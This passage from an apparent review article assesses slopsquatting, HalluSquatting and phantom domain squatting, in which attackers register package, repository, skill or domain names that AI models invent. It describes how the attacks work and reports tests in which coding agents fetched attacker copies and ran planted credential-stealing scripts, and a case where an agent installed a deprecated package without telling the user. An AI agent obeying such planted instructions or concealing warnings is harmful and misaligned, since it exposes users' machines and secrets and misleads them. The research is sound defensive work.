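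As Eriksen says, nobody was harmed. If the package had been malicious, npm's decision to stop running install scripts by default would not have helped, because `npx` also runs the package's own program. `npx` asks for confirmation before it downloads a new package, but Eriksen expects most people and agents to agree without checking.

Unclaimed names can also come from human error. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls that when he followed the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, the package he was supposed to run did not exist. A search like his finds names from both human error and AI hallucination, and an attacker can use either.

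### PhantomRaven and `unused-imports`

In October 2025, Koi Security reported 126 malicious packages on npm with more than 86,000 downloads in total. It attributed them to a single publisher and named the campaign PhantomRaven. Each package seemed to contain only a script that printed a greeting, but it also listed a dependency by web address instead of by name, which npm allows. When somebody installed the package, npm fetched the dependency from the publisher's own server and ran its install script. Scanners that looked only at the files on npm found nothing wrong. According to Sonatype's *PhantomRaven*, an early version of one package contained malware directly, and later versions used the hidden dependency.

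The script searched the computer for the developer's email address, collected details of the machine and of any automated build system, and sent everything to the publisher's server.

Koi Security describes the campaign as slopsquatting. It says the publisher registered names that assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT invent, and that developers installed the packages on the assistants' advice. But its report includes no model answer containing one of the names. Koi also says it found other developers' packages that depended on PhantomRaven packages, and it calls those developers victims of AI recommendations. The dependencies are evidence that somebody used the PhantomRaven packages, but not that a model suggested them.

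One of its examples is `unused-imports`, whose real name is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The package is an add-on for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. A model could easily shorten that name, but so could a person, because ESLint's configuration files have long let users leave out the `eslint-plugin-` part. Many other names on the list are real names without their usual prefix. Some look like the names of particular companies' internal packages, which would point to dependency confusion. The publisher could have collected many of these names from public code without using a model.

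Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages that the same publisher had uploaded between November 2025 and February 2026, using more than 50 disposable accounts. The collecting script was identical to the original in 257 of its 259 lines. They also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they suggest that for one group of names the publisher was counting on developers to forget a prefix when typing, which is a human mistake.

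After Misal and Raj published their findings in March 2026, the package publisher contacted them and denied any malicious intent, saying the data was meant to prove to companies that their build systems were vulnerable, as evidence for disclosures or possible bug bounty reports. Misal and Raj softened their wording. They also noted that the script did not seem to have taken any passwords or access keys, whereas Koi Security had described the theft of npm tokens and GitHub credentials. By then, one of the publisher's servers was sending a harmless greeting instead of the script. On the OpenSourceMalware podcast, McCarty described the publisher as a well-known bounty researcher who mostly works on dependency confusion and sometimes crosses ethical lines.

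The packages could still reasonably be treated as malware. They collected far more data than a researcher would need to prove an installation, and the publisher could change the script at any time. The publisher did not tell users in the packages about any experiment, and users had not agreed to any of this. But one of the main real-world examples of slopsquatting may have been published by someone looking for bounties, under names that did not come from a model.

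The 86,000 downloads come to about 680 per package. If each package drew the 60 to 100 automated downloads that Eriksen sees on a first day, those downloads would account for at most 12,600 of the total. The number of victims could still be lower than the number of remaining downloads, since scanners and mirrors also fetch new versions and build systems download repeatedly.

Durnas discusses `unused-imports` as a possible slopsquatting attack without mentioning PhantomRaven. The package name is on Koi Security's list, so it should not count as a separate case. She is more cautious than Koi and says Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended. In early February 2026 the package still had 233 downloads a week, which she thinks may come from AI recommendations, old documentation or other packages that depend on it. She notes that npm has put it under a security hold but doesn't say when,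 so some or all of those downloads may have delivered only the harmless placeholder.

### Later cases

On the same June 2026 podcast, OpenSourceMalware presented an npm package that the hosts call Events Channel as an example of a hallucinated name that attackers had exploited. It had 168,000 downloads and was still on npm more than a week after McCarty reported it. He had seen it mainly in home-made MCP servers (programs that connect AI applications to outside tools and data), which would fit a model having invented the name. But the hosts did not show a model producing the name, and elsewhere in the episode they called the package a confirmed typosquat. An old, little-used package has almost the same name, so a typing error could also explain its use.

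A much larger campaign followed in August. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that an attacker uploaded more than 700 packages in 48 hours. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) dates the discovery to 5 August and counts 789 different packages. In the packages OpenSourceMalware examined, the malware ran as soon as a developer's program loaded the package, without an install script, and downloaded a second program that could steal data and control the computer remotely.

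The evidence that the names came from a model is weak. Despite its title, OpenSourceMalware's article says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* notes that many of them contain the same short strings, such as "bnpl", short for "buy now, pay later". Compare the Cloud's *Sonatype Identifies 846-Package npm Campaign Using Automated Account Creation* attributes the names to a program that recombined parts of legitimate package names. An attacker who wants to exploit models' mistakes has little reason to generate names this way, because no model would ever suggest most of them.

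The malicious package in Churilov's data has a firmer connection to a model, because at least one of his models invented the name in April 2026, before the package existed, and somebody later uploaded malware under it. He does not print the name. The uploader may have got it from a model or chosen it independently.

The table grades each case as evidence of a slopsquatting attack on real users.

| Case | Did a model produce the name? | Was the code malicious? | Is there a documented victim? | Evidence of an attack |
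|---|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes, repeatedly | No, empty test package | No | None, but strong evidence of demand |
| `react-codeshift` | Very probably | No, empty placeholder | No | None, but shows how a name can spread |
| PhantomRaven, including `unused-imports` | Not shown | Yes in effect, though the publisher denies malicious intent | None named | Weak |
| Events Channel | Claimed, not shown | Reported as malicious | None named | Weak |
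| Flooding Dropper | Not shown, and unlikely for most names | Yes | None named | Weak, though the malware was real |
| Unnamed npm package in Churilov's data | Yes, before anyone registered it | Yes, according to its malware record | No | Moderate |

None of these cases involves all three of a package name shown to have come from a model, malicious code and an identified victim. Such a case would be hard to document even if it had happened. A package manager's records show which package a machine installed, but not why somebody asked for it. To connect an infection to a model, an investigator would also need the chat or the agent's log from before the installation. The victim may not have kept it, and a company has little reason to publish it after a break-in.

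## When an agent fetches the invented resource itself

In the cases so far, a person usually had a chance to see the invented name, either in a chat window or in a copied file. With an agent, the person may not get that chance. A developer who asks a coding assistant to clone a project normally gives only the project's name, and the agent works out the exact address, downloads the files and starts reading them.

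HalluSquatting is an attack on this kind of request. The attacker registers the repository or add-on names that agents invent and places instructions for those agents there. Aya Spira of Tel Aviv University and five co-authors presented it in July 2026 in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, the study that also tested how often Cursor searches the web.

### What the attacker needs

A repository's address on GitHub, the largest public host for code, combines the owner's account name with the project's name. The owner is often an individual whose account name has nothing to do with the project, so people remember only the project's name. The agent has to supply the account name, either by looking it up or from what the model learned in training.

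The attacker starts with GitHub's public list of trending projects, because many people will be asking their agents for those. The attacker asks models for each project many times, counts the addresses they give, and registers the most common wrong address that is still free. The attacker then puts text there for the agent to read. After that, some users who ask for the real project get the attacker's version. The attacker never contacts these users and doesn't need to know who they are.

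The second half of the attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if they came from the user. Attackers have usually had to deliver such text to a particular victim, for example in an email or a calendar invitation, but here the agent fetches it. One registered name can reach everybody who asks for the same popular project, and an agent that can run commands can install more software. The researchers therefore argue that an attacker could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control.

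The paper reports only controlled tests of HalluSquatting, and the researchers did not build a botnet. However, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware*, classes the attack as one that has already caused harm.

### New projects and old ones

The researchers first tested models without an agent or a search tool. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to download each of 15 projects, and repeated every request 100 times, which gave 9,000 answers. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub, and the other five dated from 2013 to 2018.

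The answers were wrong 92.4 percent of the time for the recent projects and 0.9 percent of the time for the old ones. Six models answered questions about each of the ten recent projects, and in 53 of those 60 combinations the model never gave the right owner.

The researchers attribute the gap to training cutoffs, since a model can't have learned who owns a project created after its training data ends. The results mostly fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time about two projects from January and February 2025, while all six models were wrong every time about the four projects from late November and December.

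The old and recent projects also differ in popularity. Each of the old ones had more than 180,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), while most of the recent ones had between 8,000 and 51,000. The researchers separately tested a sixteenth project, from September 2024. Opus had named the owners of two younger projects, but it named this one's owner in only 2 percent of its answers, and the other five models did no better. For a model to name a project's owner reliably, the project probably has to be widely discussed before the model's training cutoff, not merely exist by then.

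Newer models' training data will cover the projects of 2025 but not next month's trending projects, so an attacker can move on to those.

### Wrong addresses and registrable ones

A wrong address is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can register it. Each GitHub username belongs to one account, so if the model names an owner that already exists, an outsider cannot publish anything under that name. The download then fails, or the user gets an unrelated project of the same name. In other answers, the model left a placeholder where the owner's name should be, and nobody could register that either.

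For the recent projects, 27 percent of the answers (1,602 of 6,000) gave an owner that did not exist on GitHub, with the share ranging from 2.8 to 58 percent depending on the project. The models were nearly always wrong about new projects, but fewer than a third of the wrong answers named an owner that an attacker could register. The Hacker News repeats the paper's figures of 85 percent for repositories and 100 percent for skills, which are the highest rates in any setting, not averages.

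Even the 27 percent is an estimate. The researchers counted an owner name as registrable if no GitHub account used it, but they registered only one of these names for the repository tests. GitHub could refuse some of the others, as PyPI refuses some package names.

The wrong answers also varied widely. The models produced 1,616 different addresses for the recent projects, and only 18 of those available to register came from more than one model. But an attacker needs only one available address per project that models give often. For five of the ten projects, the most common answer across all six models was available and made up 23 to 35 percent of the answers. For the other five, the most common answer was already registered, and in three cases it was the project's real address.

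### Searching before fetching

An agent can look up the owner, but it does not always do so. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, searched the web in about 15 percent of 500 requests for the recent projects. Of the 500 requests, 287 produced a usable address, and 235 of those addresses were wrong. About 26 percent of all requests produced an address an attacker could have registered.

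In the clearest comparison, the researchers sent the command-line version of Cursor 1,500 requests for five recent projects, using three models and up to nine wordings, and got 1,381 usable addresses.

| | Correct address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The model, not random assignment, determined which requests involved a search, so the two rows contain different mixtures of models and wordings. Those differences can hardly explain a gap this wide. In a separate test on all ten recent projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always right when it searched and always wrong when it did not.

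The 99.1 percent would be misleading as a general rate, though, because all five projects were new. The same models answered correctly for nearly all the old projects without searching, so searching matters most for new projects, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

Many of the 62 errors that remained after a search involved one project that shares its name with others. A search for that name finds several real projects, so the agent has to guess which one the user meant.

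How often an agent searches can change from one version to the next. The researchers compared the January and April 2026 versions of Cursor's command-line tool, using the same model and the sixteenth project. The January version searched in 5 to 15 percent of runs and gave a wrong address in 65 to 75 percent. When told directly to clone the project, the April version searched 95 percent of the time and was wrong in 5.6 percent of its answers. When asked to print the command instead, it was still wrong 90 percent of the time. These figures apply only to the versions tested, which automatic updates may soon replace.

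### Skills

The researchers ran a second set of tests on skills, the kind of instruction file that had spread the name `react-codeshift`. They used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. It can run commands and read files by default. Its official marketplace, ClawHub, offers more than 56,000 skills.

Every skill on ClawHub has a display name for people and a separate unique identifier for software. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the agent has to turn that name into the identifier. The agent may drop a word, or assume that the identifier looks like the display name when the publisher chose something different. Either mistake may produce an identifier that nobody has registered.

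Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the researchers asked OpenClaw for 14 skills ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials, it chose an identifier that the paper classes as unregistered, and in the other 13 it found the right skill. They then asked for the marketplace's second most downloaded skill, using four different models. OpenClaw failed to find it in all 40 attempts, and in 38 of them it chose the same unregistered identifier. Two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made the same kinds of mistake.

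These rates are very high, but the researchers picked the skills because they fit the two patterns. Half had names containing a word that agents tend to drop, and the other half had identifiers unlike their display names. The 127 trials therefore show that an attacker can find skills for which the agent nearly always fails, but not how often it fails on an ordinary skill.

The mistakes also have a different cause from those with repositories. ClawHub's guide for agents on installing skills repeats one word many times. The researchers suspected that models treat this word as filler and remove it from the user's request. They gave the guide to six chat models and asked what command an assistant should run. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers, but in only 17 of 60 when the researchers replaced it throughout the guide with other words. Ten of those 17 came from Claude Opus 4.6, which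 dropped the word every time with both versions of the guide. A large part of the problem therefore comes from the guide, which ClawHub could rewrite.

### When looking something up does not help

Nobody appears to have repeated the repository experiments. In the closest work, *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users ask for a recommendation instead of naming the skill they want. They sent 15,000 requests to 12 systems (four models on their own and eight agents). A third of the requests came from developers' forum posts, and the rest from descriptions of real skills. They counted a name as invented only if they could not find it in any skill registry they checked or on GitHub.

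Invented names made up between 6.5 and 62.0 percent of the different names each system recommended. All but one of the systems could search the web, and the researchers had told them to leave the answer empty if they were unsure.

Yuan and colleagues think web search fails as a check because models often turn a task description into a plausible name. A search for that name finds plenty of pages about the task, which the agent takes as confirmation even though no skill has that name. Cursor's searches worked better, probably because a search for a trending project usually leads to the project's own page. In a separate test on four open models, the researchers supplied the names of the ten closest real skills with each request, and the average share of invented names fell from 40.8 to 3.2 percent.

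These percentages are not comparable with the 127 in 140, because the researchers counted each different name once, however often it came up, and left out requests that produced no name. Claude Code, for instance, recommended nothing for 91 percent of the requests, and 81 of the 234 names it did give were invented. Claude Code would look much safer if the researchers had counted per request.

They also tested whether an attacker could use an invented name to get a skill installed. They chose a name that Claude Code reliably invented for one request and published a harmless skill under it on GitHub. In an isolated test environment, Claude Code recommended the name again, and when they told it to install the skill, it found and installed theirs. This was a single case, but it is consistent with the warning by Spracklen and colleagues that once an attacker has registered an invented name, looking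 it up seems to confirm that it is real.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* also reports ClawHub tests on three skills whose documentation is in Chinese. After the researchers published copies with English names, ClawHub's own search ranked the copies first for English requests and left the genuine skills out of the top ten. An agent that searched ClawHub before installing would have picked the copy.

An agent can also check a package and ignore a warning that it is outdated. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an outdated MCP server. In one session, the agent checked the package on npm, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. These servers exist, so their names were not hallucinations, but in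 98 percent of the sessions the agent seems to have taken the name from its training data rather than from the user. Glow Labs looked only at sessions with an outdated server, so this figure doesn't show how often agents choose one.

In other cases, the bad name is in a page the agent consults. Many websites now publish files for AI agents to read. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors, and found 120 whose files referred to packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered some of the names and published packages that did nothing except report back when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

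Unlike the HalluSquatting tests, this experiment reached real company networks. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because the unclaimed names could equally have come from typos or from renamed or abandoned packages. But it shows that agents will install an unvetted package because a web page mentions it.

### From the download to running code

For the full attack on coding assistants, the HalluSquatting researchers used the sixteenth project. They registered the incorrect owner name that models most often gave for it, put a copy of the real project there, and asked each of six assistants for the project 20 times. They counted how often the assistant fetched their copy and how often it then followed the planted instructions. In the main version, this meant running a script that searched the computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the researchers' server. The test computers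 held only fake passwords and keys.

| Coding assistant | Model | Fetched the researchers' copy | Then ran the planted script | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor, command line | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
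| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |

In a second version, the planted text told the agent to misuse its own tools, for instance by sending the researchers a summary of the conversation. This worked in 20 percent of runs on Cursor and 35 percent on Gemini CLI.

After downloading the project, Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read its documentation immediately and ran the script without a further request. With Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat, the user first had to ask an innocent question, such as how to run the project.

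The personal assistants did worse, with overall attack success rates from 40 to 100 percent. The lowest rate was for OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 Codex, the only combination that read all of a skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused. OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw with Claude models ran the hidden code every time. But NanoClaw keeps its agent in an isolated container, and its developers pointed out that the code never escaped it.

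These tests show that the whole chain can work on products people use, but they are a poor guide to how often it would. The coding results rest on a single project that was unusually favorable to an attacker. When the researchers tested the six models without an agent, an average of about 57 percent of the answers for this project gave the same unclaimed address, compared with at most 35 percent for any of the ten recent projects. With 20 trials, a measured 25 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 50 percent. Each assistant also ran on a different model, so the table can't show whether Windsurf itself is riskier than Copilot Chat or was running a more easily fooled model during the test. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study.

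The overall figure for the personal assistants is a product of two separate tests. The researchers first measured how often an assistant installed a harmless copy of a skill from ClawHub. They then added the malicious part to the copy on their own computer and measured how often the assistant acted on it. Their ethics section describes the same procedure for the repository, although another passage implies that the public repository briefly held the planted text.

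GitHub's and ClawHub's malware checks therefore had little or nothing to find. ClawHub told the researchers that its reviews and scans are meant to block malicious skills, so an attacker would need to do more than register a name. These checks may well stop careless attackers, but The Hacker News notes that in June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several marketplaces' scanners in under an hour.

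Another barrier is that most of these agents ask for the user's approval before running a command, unless the user has turned this off. Cline, however, approved some commands by default when the researchers tested it. Asking for approval helps only if the user notices something wrong, and a user who has just asked for a project will probably see nothing odd in a request to run its setup script.

No vendor appears to have announced a change aimed specifically at HalluSquatting since July. Cursor's command-line tool began searching more before the paper was public, and the researchers don't say why.

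### Two separate faults

HalluSquatting depends on two faults: the agent goes to an invented address, and then it acts on what it finds there. Slopsquatting needs only the first, because a malicious package contains code that runs when somebody installs or loads it. Cloning a repository only copies files, and nothing happens until a person or an agent runs one of them.

The two faults vary independently. Copilot Chat fetched the researchers' copy in 7 of 20 runs and ran the script every time it did. Cursor's command-line version fetched the copy 17 times but ran the script 6 times. Their overall rates are nearly the same, but Copilot Chat would gain most from checking addresses, and Cursor's tool would also gain more from this than its low execution rate suggests.

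Inventing addresses and obeying hidden instructions are separate faults, so fixing one doesn't fix the other. An agent that always found the right address could still follow instructions hidden in a genuine project, a web page or an email. If it ignored all hidden instructions but fetched from an invented address, the attacker's project would still end up on the user's computer, where the user might run it.

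The faults are also hard to tell apart in some cases. Some of the planted text was openly addressed to AI agents and included an order to run a command at once. An agent that obeys this has plainly confused a stranger's text with its user's wishes. But the planted script came with ordinary-looking documentation that recommended running it as a setup check and did not mention AI. A human developer who had downloaded the same project might have followed that advice. The agent wrongly trusted the project because it mistook it for the one the user had asked for. Getting the address right therefore matters more than resisting instructions when an attacker writes convincing documentation.

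*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious skill can steer an agent towards packages of the attacker's choice in later, unrelated coding tasks. A user who installs one wrong skill may therefore also receive bad package names that the model would not have invented by itself.

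## Invented web addresses and wrong security advice

Models also invent ordinary web addresses, such as one for a bank's login page, and an attacker can buy some of these and put a fake page there. Models sometimes give wrong security advice too, for example that a fraudulent email is genuine. Such advice may leave a user less protected, but an attacker still has to find that user and a way to exploit the weakness.

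### Phantom squatting

Phantom squatting means registering a web domain that a model invents for a real brand, so that people or agents who follow the model's answer reach the attacker's site. The term comes from *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells filters against such domains.

The team wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, or about 750 per brand, and sent them to two small, inexpensive models from 2025 at three temperature settings. It designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, which wrongly assumed that outsiders could expect to find one. The team ignored answers that contained no web address.

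The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455 (37 percent) were dead. Because of the leading prompts and the ignored answers, this percentage is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would receive a dead address.

Most of the dead addresses are also useless to an attacker. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how models judge domain names, points out that whoever registers a domain can normally create subdomains under it. An invented subdomain of a bank's real domain, or an invented page on the bank's site, is therefore still under the bank's control. The examples below use an imaginary bank whose real domain is `bank.example`.

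| What the model invented | Example | Share of dead addresses | Who can claim it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page on a real domain | `bank.example/refunds` | 49.7% | The bank |
| A subdomain of a real domain | `refunds.bank.example` | 39.5% | The bank |
| A whole domain | `bank-refunds.example` | 10.8% | Anyone who buys it |

Unit 42's headline figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains does not fit these shares. By its own count, only about 87,630 of the dead addresses had an unregistered domain. Each address contains only one domain, so the models cannot have invented more than that many domains that an outsider could buy. The true number is probably well below that, because several addresses sometimes shared an invented domain (13 in one case). Unit 42 does not explain the difference in its study.

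The study's other widely quoted figure, 13,229 malicious URLs, is the number of addresses that threat intelligence systems had already flagged when the team checked them. They make up 0.6 percent of the 2.1 million, and about two thirds of them involved malware. The models may have learned some of these addresses from their training text. In other cases, an attacker may have registered a domain that models happen to invent. The study doesn't separate these cases, so 13,229 is not a count of phantom squatting attacks.

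The share of dead addresses is also a poor guide to which model is riskier. One model had 44.6 percent dead addresses and the other had 27.5 percent. But a fifth of the second model's dead addresses had a wholly invented domain, so it produced more than half of all the addresses an attacker could claim.

A domain usually costs around ten dollars a year, but domain sellers, unlike package registries, generally have no rules against names that resemble existing ones. Someone can usually buy a domain containing a bank's name, and the bank has to complain afterwards.

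### Whether attackers took the domains from a model

Unit 42 kept a list of the unregistered domains its models had invented and watched for anyone registering them. In five of the six cases it describes, the models produced the domain 23 to 51 days before somebody registered it.

In the most detailed case, both models invented a domain for a national postal service's online marketplace on 8 March 2026. On 31 March, an attacker registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected payment details and identity documents. Files on the server showed the attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant. In another case, a domain combining a postal service's name with "app" offered a malicious Android app.

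Unit 42 concludes that the attacker in the marketplace case arrived at the domain the same way Unit 42's own models did, but the evidence doesn't show this. In the logs Unit 42 describes, the assistant copies the shop and writes the site's code but doesn't choose a domain name.

Fraudsters may also have chosen some of these names without a model's help. Several of the domains combine a brand name with an ordinary word such as "login", "app" or "business". Fraudsters have long registered names like these, a practice that *ClaimMirage* calls combosquatting. For example, a criminal imitating a bank's business portal could easily think of adding "business" to the bank's name.

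The sixth case supports this explanation. An attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on 1 April 2025, about 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. This is equally good evidence that attackers think of the same names unaided, though the team presents it as proof that models' inventions are predictable. The case also conflicts with the team's statement that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains, because one model came out in June 2025. Its training data may well have ended before April, but its release date does not prove that.

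The study also doesn't report how many of the listed domains people registered, or how often they register equally plausible domains that no model invented. With tens of thousands of brand-like names on a list, criminals would register some by chance. Churilov's package survey at least reported the first of these numbers.

The study also doesn't identify any victims. It doesn't count visitors to the fake sites or explain how they got there, and phishing sites usually get their visitors from emails and text messages. The cases do show that a model can guess some of the domains criminals will use, weeks in advance, which is useful to a brand's security team even if the criminals didn't get the domains from a model.

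### Asking a model where to log in

The security company Netcraft ran the best-known test with ordinary questions. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025), its researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' websites. In one prompt, the user had lost a bookmark and asked for the login page, and in another, the user wanted to be sure of finding the official site.

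Over several rounds, the models produced 131 different hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the server) across 97 domains. The right brand owned 64 of the domains (66 percent), and unrelated businesses owned 5 (5 percent). The other 28 (29 percent) were unregistered, were parked or had no active content. An attacker could not register all 28, because a parked domain already has an owner who isn't using it.

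Rashid infers that more than one in three users could end up on a site that the brand doesn't own. The percentages don't support this, because they count each distinct domain once, however often the models gave it. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times, giving the right domain 95 times and a different wrong one each of the other five times. By Netcraft's method, five of its six domains are wrong, although only 5 percent of users would have received a wrong answer. The published results don't include how often the models gave each domain, so the risk to a user could be much lower than a third.

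The models reportedly did worse on credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms than on global companies. Rashid suggests that small institutions appear less often in training data. The pattern matches the HalluSquatting result that models gave the correct owners of famous repositories but only guesses for obscure ones. The brands most exposed to invented addresses therefore tend to have smaller security teams.

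Even after a user opens a fake login page, the attacker usually needs the user to type in a password or download something. When an agent fetches the page itself, the attacker may not need the user to do either, as in HalluSquatting.

### What web search changes

Netcraft's report doesn't mention using web search in its test, but many chatbots now use it to look up addresses. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated by 613 people. In answers that used web search, nearly all the cited addresses came from the search results, and only 1 to 2 percent were hallucinated.

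Other tools invent addresses more often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3 to 13 percent of the citation addresses from the tools it tested were hallucinated. Deep research agents, which search many sources and write a long report, had the highest rates. Both studies count whole addresses, so an invented page on a newspaper's real site would count even though an attacker could not claim it. The share that an attacker could register is probably smaller.

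The low rate for chatbots applies only when they search. In the donated data, ChatGPT searched in about 6 percent of its replies, although the share has been rising. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3 searched in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. Most of those prompts didn't ask for an address, and a model may be more likely to search when a prompt does, so the counts don't show how often a model would answer a request for a login page from memory.

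### Real scam pages that assistants repeat

Search brings a different risk, because an address that exists can still be fraudulent. Rashid describes asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo. The top result was a fake page on Google Sites, a free website builder, and the real site was further down.

In this case, the attacker had already built the page, and the search engine found it. The model invented nothing, though news reports often group this case with invented addresses. This kind of attacker has to get a page into search results but does not have to predict what a model will make up. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven AI search engines and found that they frequently gave malicious addresses in reply to harmless questions.

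Models can also repeat scam addresses from their training data without searching. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case with a known victim. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency tokens on the trading platform pump.fun, which had no official service that programs could use for trading. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the user's private key, which controls the money in a cryptocurrency wallet, to a fraudulent service. The user ran the code and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

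Because the user published the whole conversation, this case has evidence of the model's answer, the malicious service and an identified loss, which no known slopsquatting case has. But the criminals had built the service and spread documentation for it on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites where developers and AI companies would find it, so this was not a case of registering an address that ChatGPT had made up. Rashid also found at least five people who had copied the fraudulent code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI-assisted programming.

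Chen and colleagues measured how common such output is by creating roughly 265,000 programming requests from real scam pages. They gave the requests to four models, and on average 4.2 percent of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then gave seven newer models 1,377 requests that had led all four original models to produce malicious addresses. The newer models did the same for 12.9 to 47.3 percent of these requests. The researchers warn that these higher rates come from a deliberate stress test. The 4.2 percent figure doesn't show how often ordinary requests produce malicious addresses either, because every request was based on a scam page.

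### Claimable links in generated code

Generated code can contain invented web addresses that a developer never opens. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, looked for such addresses in the answers of four older models, two from OpenAI's GPT series and two based on Meta's Llama 3.1. They used 419,128 coding prompts based on Stack Overflow questions and 20,010 prompts about automated build systems.

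One risk comes from content delivery networks (CDNs), which store copies of files and deliver them quickly to websites. Some CDNs will serve any file from any npm package named in the link. A model may write a link to a real CDN with the name of a nonexistent package. If an attacker publishes a package under that name on npm, the CDN will deliver the attacker's file. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented packages in such links, depending on the model.

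This attack works like slopsquatting, except that the developer doesn't install anything. The attacker's code runs in the browser of everyone who visits the web page, not on the developer's computer, so npm's new limits on install scripts don't help. The mistake may also go unnoticed for longer, because a page with one missing script often still loads.

Whole domains were less of a problem. Between 1.7 and 3.4 percent of the domains in the generated code were available to buy, depending on the model, according to a check with the domain seller GoDaddy. Some of these had once been real, such as the former website of an image-editing library that still had 433 downloads a week.

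The models invented names most often for build systems. Many projects use a service such as GitHub Actions, which runs a list of steps whenever somebody changes the code. Each step can call a plugin, which the service downloads from a GitHub repository and runs. Between 70 and 96 percent of the plugins that the models named did not exist.

An attacker could not have claimed all of the missing plugins, because only 15 to 35 percent of their GitHub accounts were free to register. One model named 26 plugins under the same non-existent account, so registering that account would have given an attacker control of all 26. A malicious plugin could do serious damage, because build systems often hold the passwords and keys that a project uses to publish its software.

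Attackers can't claim some of the missing items. Between 13 and 23 percent of the external files the code tried to load were missing from domains that did exist. Only the domain's owner can put a file there, so the result is a broken feature. The models also sometimes invented version numbers for real plugins. An attacker could use one only by persuading the plugin's maintainers to accept that version.

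The models in this study are now several generations old. On average, the two GPT models and two Llama models shared less than 1 percent of the domains, accounts or packages they invented. Li and Gao measured what an outsider could claim, but they report no case of someone doing so and harming a user.

### Kinds of wrong security advice

Some advice names a remedy that does not exist, such as a privacy setting that an app has never had. The user will usually notice, though they may waste time or give up. A real remedy that doesn't fit the problem is harder to spot. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined advice for people whose partners or others use technology to monitor or harass them. More than 60 percent of a GPT model's answers to questions about hidden listening devices and about shared cloud accounts included advice to find and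 remove spyware, which addresses neither problem. Someone who follows this advice may wrongly believe the monitoring has stopped.

Other advice weakens a system. A model might generate instructions to turn off a firewall so that a game will connect, or to give every account full access to a folder. These instructions usually solve the problem the user asked about, so the user has little reason to question them.

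A model gives false reassurance when a user asks whether an email or website is safe and it wrongly answers yes. The email or website is unchanged, but the user is no longer cautious about it. An attacker can sometimes encourage this mistake. *ClaimMirage* reports that claims written into a domain name can change a model's judgement of whether the domain is a threat. In that case, the attacker manipulates what the model reads rather than waiting for it to make a mistake.

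Insecure generated code resembles bad advice, and researchers have studied it since at least 2022, when a team tested GitHub Copilot for common programming weaknesses. Li and Gao found that between 4.6 and 7.0 percent of the outside components in the code their models generated were versions with known vulnerabilities. Up to 2.2 percent of the build configurations would have let an outsider run commands by proposing a change with a specially written title. In these cases, an attacker has nothing to register and can exploit the flaw only in projects that have adopted the code.

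### How accurate the advice is

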